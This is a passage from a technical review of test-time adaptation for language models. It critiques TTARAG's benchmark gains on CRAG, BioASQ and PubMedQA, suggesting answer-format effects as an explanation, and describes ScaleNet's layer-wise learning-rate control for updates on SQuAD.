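On CRAG, TTARAG's gain for Llama-3.1-8B is about 57 questions out of 2,706. The same model scored 31.6, practically the same as with TTARAG, when asked to reason step by step with no change to its weights. Predicting whole passages instead of only their second parts gave 30.8, so splitting the passages accounts for about half of TTARAG's gain. TTARAG took 2.45 seconds per question, compared with 0.36 for ordinary retrieval and 4.32 for step-by-step reasoning.

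The hypothesis about domain language probably doesn't explain the 19-point gain on BioASQ. Biomedical prose is further from the model's training data than web pages about films, but three fragments of text are very little to learn a domain's language from. In the experiments of Nishida and colleagues, 500 PubMed passages raised BERT's F1 by 3.3 points. It would be surprising if three fragments produced a gain six times as large in a model trained on far more text.

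The search results also differed. For the biomedical sets, a keyword search returned five whole passages from the research literature. For CRAG, a ranking model picked 20 sentences from web pages, and the first five pages contained the needed information for only about 69% of questions. A model probably learns less from scattered sentences, some from the wrong page, than from whole passages, and updating it on the search results cannot supply an answer that the search missed.

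The answer format is the explanation I would check first if the work were being repeated.

 

PubMedQA accepts only "yes", "no" or "maybe", and "yes" is correct for a little over half of its questions, so always answering "yes" would score about 55. Llama's adapted scores of 57.4 and 54.0 are close to that. ChatGLM's score of 19.8 before adaptation is below random guessing, which suggests that many of its replies gave none of the three answers. A few training steps could fix that without improving its reading comprehension.

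On BioASQ, three different models started with scores between 51 and 56, about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. BioASQ has several question types, and Sun and colleagues do not say which they used. If most were yes-or-no questions and the answer was usually "yes", an update that made the model more likely to answer "yes" would raise the score considerably.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each reply matched the reference, and it agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled replies. An error rate of 2% cannot produce a 19-point gain. But BioASQ supplies only 12% of the test questions, so a random sample of 100 would include about a dozen of its replies, too few to show whether the judge treats vague biomedical answers differently before and after adaptation. Two easy controls would resolve most of the uncertainty.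 One is to count the "yes" answers before and after the update, and the other is to update the model on passages retrieved for a different question.

TTARAG also trains on every retrieved passage in the same way, whether or not it is relevant to the question. *EASE-TTT* (2026), a method for long documents, addresses this weakness. It retrieves the extracts most relevant to the question but keeps the whole document in the prompt. It then uses the positions of those extracts to guide the update, so that the model learns to attend to the parts that contain the evidence.

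### Choosing how far each layer moves

A few training steps on one prompt can easily do harm. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, study the case where the model trains on its own prompt $x$, which for SQuAD consists of the instructions, the passage and the question. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, one step changes the log probability of the correct answer $y$ by approximately

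$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log P(x),\;\nabla_\theta \log P(y\mid x)\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A training step on the passage then makes the answer more likely too, whereas a negative inner product means the step makes the answer less likely. The sign cannot be computed without knowing the answer.

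A small network, ScaleNet, sets the size of each update using the model's internal representation of the prompt. It sets a separate multiplier for every layer and step. The updates change only LoRA weights, which are reset for each prompt. The table gives ROUGE-Lsum, a word-overlap score, on a 0 to 100 scale for 300 SQuAD questions.

| Model | No update | Five steps, fixed rate | Five steps, one learned rate per step | Five steps, learned rate per layer and step |
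|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 70.8 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.2 | 76.3 | 54.0 | 83.1 |

A fixed learning rate lowered both scores. On a broader set of tasks, it raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's average loss per answer token from 2.2 to 11.5 in five steps. Layer-wise control helped on SQuAD, but Qwen's score collapsed when every layer shared one learned rate, so the rates leave little margin for error. Training on the prompt works more reliably when the prompt contains the answer. On open questions with no passage in the prompt, the layer-wise method raised Qwen's score from 13.2 to 17.1 but lowered Llama's from 27.7 to 25.1.

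ScaleNet, the network that controls the updates at answer time, was trained on about 30,000 answered examples for each dataset and model. The updates themselves need no labels, but for SQuAD, ScaleNet's training labels came from the same domain as the test. The comparison omits ordinary fine-tuning on those examples, the obvious alternative for anyone who has them. The useful experiment for a team with labels only for Wikipedia would be to train ScaleNet on SQuAD and test it on product reviews or biomedical abstracts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a ScaleNet trained on one dataset may not transfer to very different tasks.
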